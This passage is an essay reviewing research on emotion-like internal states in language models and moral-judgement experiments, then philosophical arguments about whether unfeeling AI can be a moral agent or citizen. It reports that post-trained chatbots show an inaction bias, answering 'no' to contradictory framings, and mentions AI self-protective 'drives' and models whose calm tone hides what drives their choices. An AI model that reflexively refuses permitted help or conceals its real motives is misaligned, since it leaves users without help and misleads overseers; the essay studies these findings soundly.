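The model also uses the same vectors for its users, for invented characters and for itself. An active "angry" vector may therefore mean only that the model is representing a character's anger, just as a novelist can write a furious letter for a character without being furious. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Either way, the character's anger affects what the model does, so the difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour.

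Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what the models have. The two psychologists think an emotion must involve both interpreting a situation, for instance as threatening or unfair, and reorganising how the mind works in response. They don't think it requires a body or conscious feeling. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they make decisions about it faster, and they become ready to run. These changes last for a while and then fade, and Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of the fear itself.

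They accept that Claude partly does the first job, but they distrust how tidy the vectors are. In brain scans, the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and on different occasions, so a single consistent "afraid" vector looks to them more like the learned concept of fear. However, averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion no matter how much the stories differ, so the tidiness comes partly from the method and doesn't show how much the model's reactions vary.

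Goldenberg and Gross's objection about the second job is stronger. A language model goes through the same sequence of computations for each token, whether or not the "afraid" vector is active. They say that nothing speeds up, attention doesn't narrow and motivation doesn't shift. In their view, the vectors affect the output the same way any other information in the conversation does.

But they are arguing from the model's design and report no measurements of their own. The sequence of computations is fixed, but the weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on its internal activity, which an emotion vector changes. Strengthening the "afraid" vector could therefore make the model focus on threatening words, and researchers could test whether it does. Such a result would be close to the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross say would change their minds. They want to see changes in attention,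 processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses that make sense for the emotion. These changes would have to last and affect several processes at once, rather than just alter the probability of the next token. They already attribute collective fear to crowds on these grounds, although a crowd has no single brain.

If they are right, Claude has concepts of emotions but no emotions, much as the deducer might know all about anger without ever being angry. But Claude's concepts affect its behavior, unlike the deducer's knowledge.

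### Joy, remorse and a new puppy

Other researchers have studied models from the outside, by adding emotion to a moral question and seeing whether the answer changes. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 everyday situations whose morality people dispute, mostly from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In one, someone buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They made two new versions of each situation, such as "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy..." and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy...". Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

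These are the average changes from the original rating for five of the models:

| Model | With a positive emotion | With a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The smallest models, at the top of the table, changed their ratings most, and the most capable ones barely changed theirs. The other two models, however, rated actions slightly higher on average with a negative emotion.

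Saim and Jiang also had models rate claims about what people deserve, in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it's reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 3–4% for GPT-5.1.

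Four people rated 100 of the everyday situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions did not make them harsher. But four people is a very small sample, and they rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have noticed that only the emotion differed.

The emotion in this experiment belongs to the person in the story, not to the model judging them, so the results don't show that small models judge by feeling and large ones by principle. Remorse generally raised the models' ratings and relief often lowered them, the opposite of what we would expect if the models simply picked up the mood of the text. A judge with no feelings could have good reason to rate people this way, because remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong, and relief may suggest that they expected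 to be caught.

It is harder to justify a model treating joy about a puppy as evidence. The small models may just have learned that cheerful words tend to appear near approving verdicts. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's steadiness reflects sound judgement or a failure to detect emotions that matter.

### Paying to punish

People will give up their own money to punish someone who has cheated a stranger, and they often say that anger makes them do it. In *Outraged AI* (2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. In each round, one player divides 30 points with another, keeping anywhere from 15 (an equal split) to 20. An observer with 10 points can give some up to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The number required varies from 0 to 9, and the observer never meets the same players again.

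A planner that wants only points would never give them up to punish someone, because it gets nothing in return. The researchers compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated observers, 1,017 from each of four models, and collected 796,100 decisions. They gave each simulated observer the age, gender and personality scores of a real participant. Before deciding, observers rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly.

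All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more often as soon as the split was slightly unequal, at 16 to 14, and greater inequality made little further difference. The price also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, punished more when punishing cost more.

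That looks like a rule, "punish any unfairness", applied with little regard for degree. But the models' reported feelings also predicted their decisions. After adjusting for the price, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. Both are reasoning models, so their training had not removed the link between reported emotions and decisions. The price did affect their decisions more than those of the two ordinary models.

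Liu and colleagues also had the observers play without rating their feelings, and both people and models punished less. The drop was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. Liu and colleagues argue that the models therefore did not just inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, and suggest that an intermediate emotional state affects the decision.

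The experiment shows that asking models about feelings changes what they do, but a model that only imitates human writing should change in the same way. Once it has written that it feels terrible about an unfair split, the most natural continuation is to do something about the split, and keeping the points is less natural than if it had mentioned no feelings. The experiment can't distinguish this imitation from an emotional state that existed before the model wrote anything.

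The models' indifference to price is also hard to interpret, because they can't turn their points into money. The human participants were paid for theirs, though only 0.01 yuan per point.

### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people. A second study, with 474 people, found the same result and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas.

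404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a case in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. These answers contradict each other, so no single principle about helping roommates could produce both, and it's hard to see what feeling about the roommate could.

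The last study counts against the idea that omission bias comes from the size principle and from people writing mostly about wrongs that are actions. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, and the pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from people in psychology experiments, also had neither.

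The likely source is therefore post-training. Developers usually want an assistant to be cautious, and refusing or recommending against something often looks like the safe answer. On the riverbank, though, a bias towards inaction could lead a model to advise against wading in. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* is consistent with this explanation. It found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet often avoided direct personal harm in dilemmas where people were more willing to accept it.

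### Does thinking change the verdict?

If models judged by something like a gut reaction, we might expect their verdicts to change when they have time to reason. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* seems to find a large effect. The paper reports the advice that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini gave when asked 1,000 times about each of two dilemmas. GPT-4o recommended diverting a runaway trolley to save more people 41.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for o1-mini. GPT-4o never recommended pushing a man off a footbridge when that was the only way to save the others, while o1-mini recommended it 40.1% of the time.

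Like o1-mini, patients with prefrontal damage are more willing to accept direct harm, but this similarity doesn't show that o1-mini lacks an emotion that GPT-4o has. The two models had different training, and GPT-4o could have learned to refuse from the many people who have written that they would refuse. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem also vary with the wording.

Madur (2026) makes a fairer comparison in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* by testing the same five models with reasoning on and off, though Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning could only be reduced to a minimum. He gave each model 100 scenarios three times in each mode and compared the majority answers. Reasoning changed the verdict in only 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, and in 9% for Qwen3.5, the most of the five. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model's three answers in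 the same mode also differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

Thinking changed the ethical theory a model said it was using (utilitarianism, for example) more often, in 9–19% of scenarios. This recalls the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick, emotional intuition and then find reasons for them. But clear-cut scenarios could also explain the result. All five models agreed on 79 of the scenarios when they answered without thinking, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may well reach the same verdict on clear cases for different reasons.

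On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, thinking raised the average number of pairs of models that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the increase was not statistically significant after Madur corrected for the number of tests he had run. Claude used an average of 33 tokens for thinking, barely a couple of sentences, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

Reasoning may have more effect on whether a model acts on its judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined two models that sometimes chose actions they judged wrong. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to their judgements than an equally long task with no moral content did. Llama-3.1's tendency to choose the wrong action was about 30% as strong as it was after the non-moral task. OLMo-3's was about 72% as strong, but a length limit usually cut off its reasoning before it had finished.

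For OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm without any further reasoning produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise. So part of the effect seems to come from a reminder of a principle the model already has. Failing to apply the principle without that reminder resembles weakness of will more than ignorance, and the remedy resembles people telling themselves to think about what they are doing.

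A model's own account of its principles is weaker evidence of how it judges. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models' explanations had nearly the same moral reasoning profile across six very different dilemmas. People usually reason differently about a theft and a medical decision, so this uniformity suggests the models had learned a style of explanation.

Even the verdicts can depend on trivial details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements didn't hold up. A judgement based on principle or sentiment shouldn't depend on what the options are called, so small differences in any of these behavioural experiments are suspect unless the researchers varied the format.

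### What imitation would explain

In stories, desperate people cheat more than calm ones, angry people punish, and people forgive those who show remorse. A system that had learned only how people write would do much the same when writing as a character in one of those states. Human-like moral behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model feels anything, since we would expect it even from a model that felt nothing.

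The emotion vectors still matter. To imitate a desperate person well, a model may need an internal state that affects its choices as desperation would. The experiments on Claude show that it has one, since strengthening or weakening the state changes what Claude does. The state can have this effect even though it came from imitation.

Imitating people in general can't fully explain models' judgments, because models also depart from what people do, for example by answering "no" to both versions of the same question. They may still be imitating a particular character, such as an adviser who worries about being blamed for recommending anything. But training that happened to reward cautious answers could produce the same bias without any such character.

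How much models rely on sentiment also depends on what the word means. If a sentiment has to be felt, none of these experiments can detect one. If the word is used broadly enough to include desires, a state that makes a model favour or avoid an activity could reasonably count as a sentiment. The experiments on Claude are then good evidence that sentiments influence a model's choices, but not that the model needs them to tell right from wrong.

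A better test would be to suppress all the emotion vectors at once and see whether the model still distinguished a lie that protects a surprise party from one that hides an affair. If it did, it would resemble the patients who kept most of their moral judgement after losing much of their emotion. If it didn't, sentimentalists would have a stronger case, though rationalists could reply that the model could no longer represent what the lie would do to anyone. The vectors that might make it care about a betrayed wife also help it represent that she is hurt, so it may be impossible to remove the caring without damaging that representation.

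## Does acting well without feeling count as morality?

Suppose a robot wades into the river and pulls the stranger out. It can explain that the stranger was drowning and that helping took little effort, and it would have stayed on the bank if the stranger had been a diver at practice. It reliably behaves this well, but it has no conscious experience and so feels nothing.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that such a robot would not be a moral agent. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and sometimes betray people, but they never feel sympathy or guilt. They lack sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

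She uses "moral agency" to mean roughly the ability to make moral judgements and have obligations to others. Whether we owe the robot anything is a separate question.

### Véliz's argument

Moral zombies can do good and harm, but so can the weather, so Véliz thinks moral agency takes more than that. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is responsible for what it does, so it makes sense to praise or blame it.
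2. To be responsible, an agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding them.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.
4. Moral zombies have never felt anything.
5. So moral zombies are not moral agents.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject step 1. As Véliz reports, they count an agent as morally accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and they require the right mental states only for responsibility. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can evaluate it as responsible. But responsibility may be too strict a test of whether an agent has any morality. A seven-year-old can know that taking his sister's money was wrong, and give it back for that reason, although we don't hold him fully responsible.

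Step 2 is more plausible. Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry heavy groceries for someone who is struggling with them. In her view, the robot is only following an instruction, and the person's aching arms don't count as a reason for it. She says you can't persuade an algorithm, only reprogram it, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist by thinking about the harm it does.

That describes a chess program well, but people can now change what a language model does by giving it an argument. Nor does it describe moral zombies, which by definition respond to arguments just as we do. Véliz accepts that a zombie would appear to respond to reasons. If it is standing on your foot and you tell it that this hurts, it will move. But she doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is really responding to your reason, so her argument depends on step 3.

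### Pain that one has never felt

Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. She thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, although sympathy comes more easily to people who have been through something similar. Even someone born unable to feel physical pain could presumably meet this condition by having felt lonely or disappointed.

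This is sensible, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. Someone whose worst injury is a stubbed toe has to learn about labour pain mostly from facts, such as how long it lasts and how desperately some women want it to stop. If that person can come to understand labour pain this way, perhaps the deducer can also learn from facts why pain matters. Véliz could answer that people who have seen some shades of blue can imagine another, but that someone blind from birth can't get the idea of blue from any description.

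She is probably right that the deducer would miss something about pain, but it might still understand the reason not to cause any. It could know that people will give up almost anything to end severe pain, and that pain stops them doing what they care about. Those facts already seem to explain why it is wrong to hurt people. And even someone who knows exactly what pain feels like, such as a torturer, may use that knowledge to cause more of it.

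Many wrongs cause no pain. If a man secretly reads his friend's diary and she never finds out, he has still wronged her. To see why, he needs to understand privacy and trust, and remembering physical pain doesn't help. Véliz might say that he must at least know how betrayal feels, but it would be odd if he had to be betrayed himself before he could understand the wrong.

Full zombies are an even harder case for her. A zombie that touched a hot stove would go into a state that did everything pain does, making it snatch its hand away, remember the stove and warn children about it. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) mentions Geoffrey Lee's similar idea of an alien species that is not conscious but has "quasi-conscious" states that function much like our conscious ones. Such beings could use their own injuries to judge how badly something would hurt someone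 else. If they still don't understand pain, having that understanding would not change anything they do, so it is hard to see why responsibility should depend on it.

### Objections that Véliz considers

A functionalist about morality would say that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. People have largely stopped asking whether a computer really understands, as long as it does what they want, and the functionalist might see no reason to treat morality differently.

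Véliz replies that engineers may never build a machine that acts fully like a moral agent, because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. The machine would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would go wrong again in the next case nobody had foreseen.

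This is a good objection to handwritten rules, but systems that learn from examples can use subtler proxies, as Claude's internal response to the Tylenol overdose suggests. The reply also can't show that zombies aren't moral agents, since zombies act exactly as we do.

Véliz cares more about a practical reply, that if we blame algorithms for the harm they cause, we will excuse the people who design and use them, and those people will become more reckless. Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. These are good reasons to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but they don't show that algorithms aren't. Blaming one party doesn't always excuse another, either. A manager who orders a clerk to falsify the accounts is still responsible, even though the clerk is a moral agent too.

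Another objection is that machines may develop something like motivation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems would acquire "basic drives" to protect themselves and gather resources. Véliz thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because human drives move us through how they feel, while an algorithm just does what its designers built it to do. She adds that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason. Her opponents deny this, so she needs a further argument for it.

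Finally, Véliz argues that greater intelligence wouldn't be enough to make today's algorithms moral agents, because intelligence doesn't guarantee moral goals. She cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and points to psychopaths, who may be very intelligent but lack moral emotions. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so she concludes that sentience, though necessary for moral agency, isn't sufficient.

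These examples show that an intelligent agent may not be moral, but they don't show that a moral agent has to feel. The orthogonality thesis may even weaken her argument, because it allows an unfeeling machine to have the goal of keeping people well.

### Feeling and caring

Véliz would deny that a machine with this goal cares about anyone. She says that for an AI that feels nothing, values are only items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks that a being unable to feel could not care, and that all its options would be "on an equal footing".

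But a planner values some options more than others. If it values the stranger's life highly enough, it will give up much more than dry clothes to save him. In one sense of "care", caring about people means having their welfare as a final goal, and so looking out for them and making sacrifices for them. This definition does not require the agent to feel anything.

In human beings, feeling and caring don't always occur together. A man may weep at a film about famine and never give to famine relief. A mother busy with her tax return may feel nothing about her daughter at that moment but still care about her. Véliz could reply that the mother is able to feel, and would feel a great deal if her daughter were in danger. So the example shows that caring doesn't require constant feeling, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings could care.

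A definition of caring could also be too broad. A thermostat acts to keep a room warm, but nobody thinks it cares about the people inside. A better test would be whether a system keeps track of what is actually good for someone. To pass, the robot would have to stop pulling on the stranger's arms and find a safer way to move him if it learned that he might have a broken neck. It would also have to help him even if it earned no reward. An unfeeling system could apparently do both.

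Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also separate feeling from caring. They say that valuing others is more than having warm feelings towards them. An unfeeling system could value others, on their view, by reliably treating their well-being as important in itself. They cite a passing remark by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that even gods without bodies could care deeply about something, because they could have the right thoughts and intentions.

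A final goal can play the role of one of Hume's calm passions, since it directs the robot's reasoning and explains why the robot went into the river. A strict follower of Hume could still object that even a calm passion is felt a little. On Michael Smith's version of Hume's theory, though, the goal counts as a desire whether or not the robot feels it.

Hume's account of moral approval is harder for the robot to satisfy. A robot with no feelings can't share other people's feelings through sympathy, so it can't feel the pleasure that Hume says approval consists of. It might want strangers to live but not approve of anyone who saves them. On his account, it could make moral judgements only if, as some interpreters think, he meant that these judgements are beliefs about what human spectators would feel.

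### Citizens without experiences

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mainly want to know whether an AI system with no experiences could be a person in politics. They use a theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, in which a full and equal member of society is anyone who has two "moral powers":

- A sense of justice is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them.
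- A conception of the good is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. The moral power is the capacity to form such a view, revise it and pursue it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. They don't think any current AI system has both, and they expect developers would have to deliberately design a system to have them.

Rawls wants citizens to act *from* principles of justice, not just in accordance with them, and this is the hardest part of the sense of justice for an unfeeling system to meet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why he required it. He was worried about people who, much like Hume's sensible knave, keep the rules only while it suits them, because a society of such people would be unstable. A system that kept to fair terms even when it could gain by cheating wouldn't cause this problem, whether or not it felt anything. Researchers could test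 whether a system does this by running it through many simulated votes, with its side sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

But reliability alone is not enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that one way to make a system reliable would be to add software that blocks actions that break the rules. A drunk man whose wife has hidden the car keys reliably stays off the road, but not out of concern for other drivers. Elsewhere in the paper, they make a better suggestion, that researchers might look inside a system to see whether the principles of justice guide its reasoning. A system that relied only on the blocking software would fail this test, but one guided by those principles could pass it without feeling anything.

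A conception of the good raises a different problem, because it is unclear how anything could be good for a robot that feels nothing, any more than showing a profit is good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Her idea of a good life doesn't include feelings, and Rawls would still respect it. An AI system might similarly want to do scientific research, and more computing power would then help it live by its own standards.

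The artist presumably does feel something when a painting goes wrong, so the comparison is imperfect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that its aims can't be good for it. Véliz could answer that there is nobody to patronise. But her claim that nobody can punish a robot looks weaker if the robot has aims, because taking away its computing power would set back its research whether or not it minded.

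Some people will say an unfeeling system can't really understand justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this real understanding "champagne understanding", as opposed to the merely sparkling kind. They imagine that unfeeling systems have worked alongside us, followed the rules and helped make everyone richer, and that we then deny them a share because they lack experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what champagne understanding would have added to the work. This is a good question about cooperation, but people may value real understanding for reasons other than its usefulness.

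Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also imagine giving a shrimp's level of sentience to a system that already has both moral powers. If persons must be sentient, this small addition would turn something with the moral status of a chair into a full citizen, which they think is wildly disproportionate. This argument is less convincing, because a small change can matter a great deal when everything else is in place, as the last digit of a safe's combination does.

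### What the political argument leaves open

Rawls designed his account of persons for societies whose citizens disagree deeply about religion and philosophy, so it can't rely on any disputed theory of the mind, including theories on which understanding or desire requires experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can set those theories aside because reasonable people reject them, and don't have to show that they are false.

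So a citizen could accept the robot as an equal in politics and still believe it has no moral life. The argument doesn't settle whether the robot understands what is wrong with cruelty, or whether it deserves moral credit for saving the stranger. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think liberals who reject Rawls's approach should find many of their points persuasive, but they admit that some won't.

The argument also doesn't force anyone to give unfeeling systems the same rights as people. One could add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, or abandon it, as Lazar briefly suggested in earlier work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to accept such systems as persons but work out afresh what humans and these systems would owe each other. For example, an AI person might be able to copy itself many times, which would make it hard to know how many votes it should have.

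Many philosophers would not go this far. According to *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, most theorists would grant full personhood only to beings that are conscious or at least have the potential to be. Véliz also assumes that how we treat any moral agent matters morally. If she is right, and only sentient beings matter in this way, an unfeeling being can't be a moral agent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this conclusion by denying that only sentient beings matter morally.

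### Robots that seem to care

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotions, a robot that only followed rules would be "psychopathic", lacking full moral agency and therefore dangerous. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) repeats this warning and applies it to military robots. Coeckelbergh suggests building robots that at least appear to have emotions. He thinks this is less strange than it sounds, because human morality also relies on appearances. We can't look into other people's minds, so we trust them partly because they seem to care.

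AIs are now often compared to psychopaths, and Nerantzi (2025) examines what they have in common, including a lack of moral emotions, in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*. But psychopaths often break rules on impulse to get something they want, which a robot with no desires wouldn't do. Kennett's example of conscientious autistic people also suggests that someone can rely heavily on explicit rules and still be serious about morality. The main danger with Coeckelbergh's robot is that its rules may not cover some case, and then nothing else will stop it from doing harm.

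A common objection to robots that display emotions is that they deceive people. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* replies that current robots can't intend to deceive, since they aren't conscious, and that nobody minds when a rabbit in a children's film seems sad. A robot's response should be judged by whether it suits the situation. Even so, designers who want people to trust their robots should for now avoid building any that seem deceptive.

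This may be reasonable for a robot that keeps someone company, but it is a poor basis for moral trust. Psychopaths are often manipulative, and a manipulative person may be good at looking sorry. We judge other people mostly by appearances and past conduct, but researchers can look inside a machine. The experiments on Claude have shown that a calm tone can hide what is driving a model's choices.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) treats appearances as evidence of what is going on inside a system. If a system keeps acting morally, even in unfamiliar situations, the simplest explanation may be that it can reason, form intentions and reflect. In that case, the paper says we may credit it with moral conduct of its own, even though a perfect mimic is possible in principle. It adds that observation alone can't settle whether a complete moral agent must be conscious.

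### Behaviour, judgement and motivation

These views agree that the robot on the riverbank behaves rightly. They disagree about whether it makes moral judgements and is moved by them:

| View | Does it judge rightly? | Is it moved to act morally? |
|---|---|---|
| Véliz | No, because it can't understand what pain means | No, because it can't value anything |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Yes, for political purposes | Yes, if it stays committed when cheating would pay |
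| Coeckelbergh | It can appear to | It can appear to, if it shows fitting emotions |
| Hume, if moral judgements are feelings | No | It has a motive to help, if an unfelt goal counts as a passion, but no moral approval |
| Hume, if they are beliefs about spectators | Yes | It has a motive to help, if an unfelt goal counts as a passion |

Kant's answer is less clear. On his view, a perfectly rational will might not need even the feeling of respect, so lack of feeling alone wouldn't rule out the robot as a moral agent.

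Even if the robot cares about people, its moral judgement may not move it to act. Suppose its final goal is to save drowning human beings, and a philosopher convinces it that it ought to save drowning dogs too. If it agrees but keeps walking past dogs, its goal alone explains what it does. If it starts pulling dogs out of the river, and nobody has rewarded it for this or changed its goals, its judgement probably caused the change. We could run this test without knowing whether the robot feels anything, although Véliz would say that a robot without feelings can't really make moral judgements.
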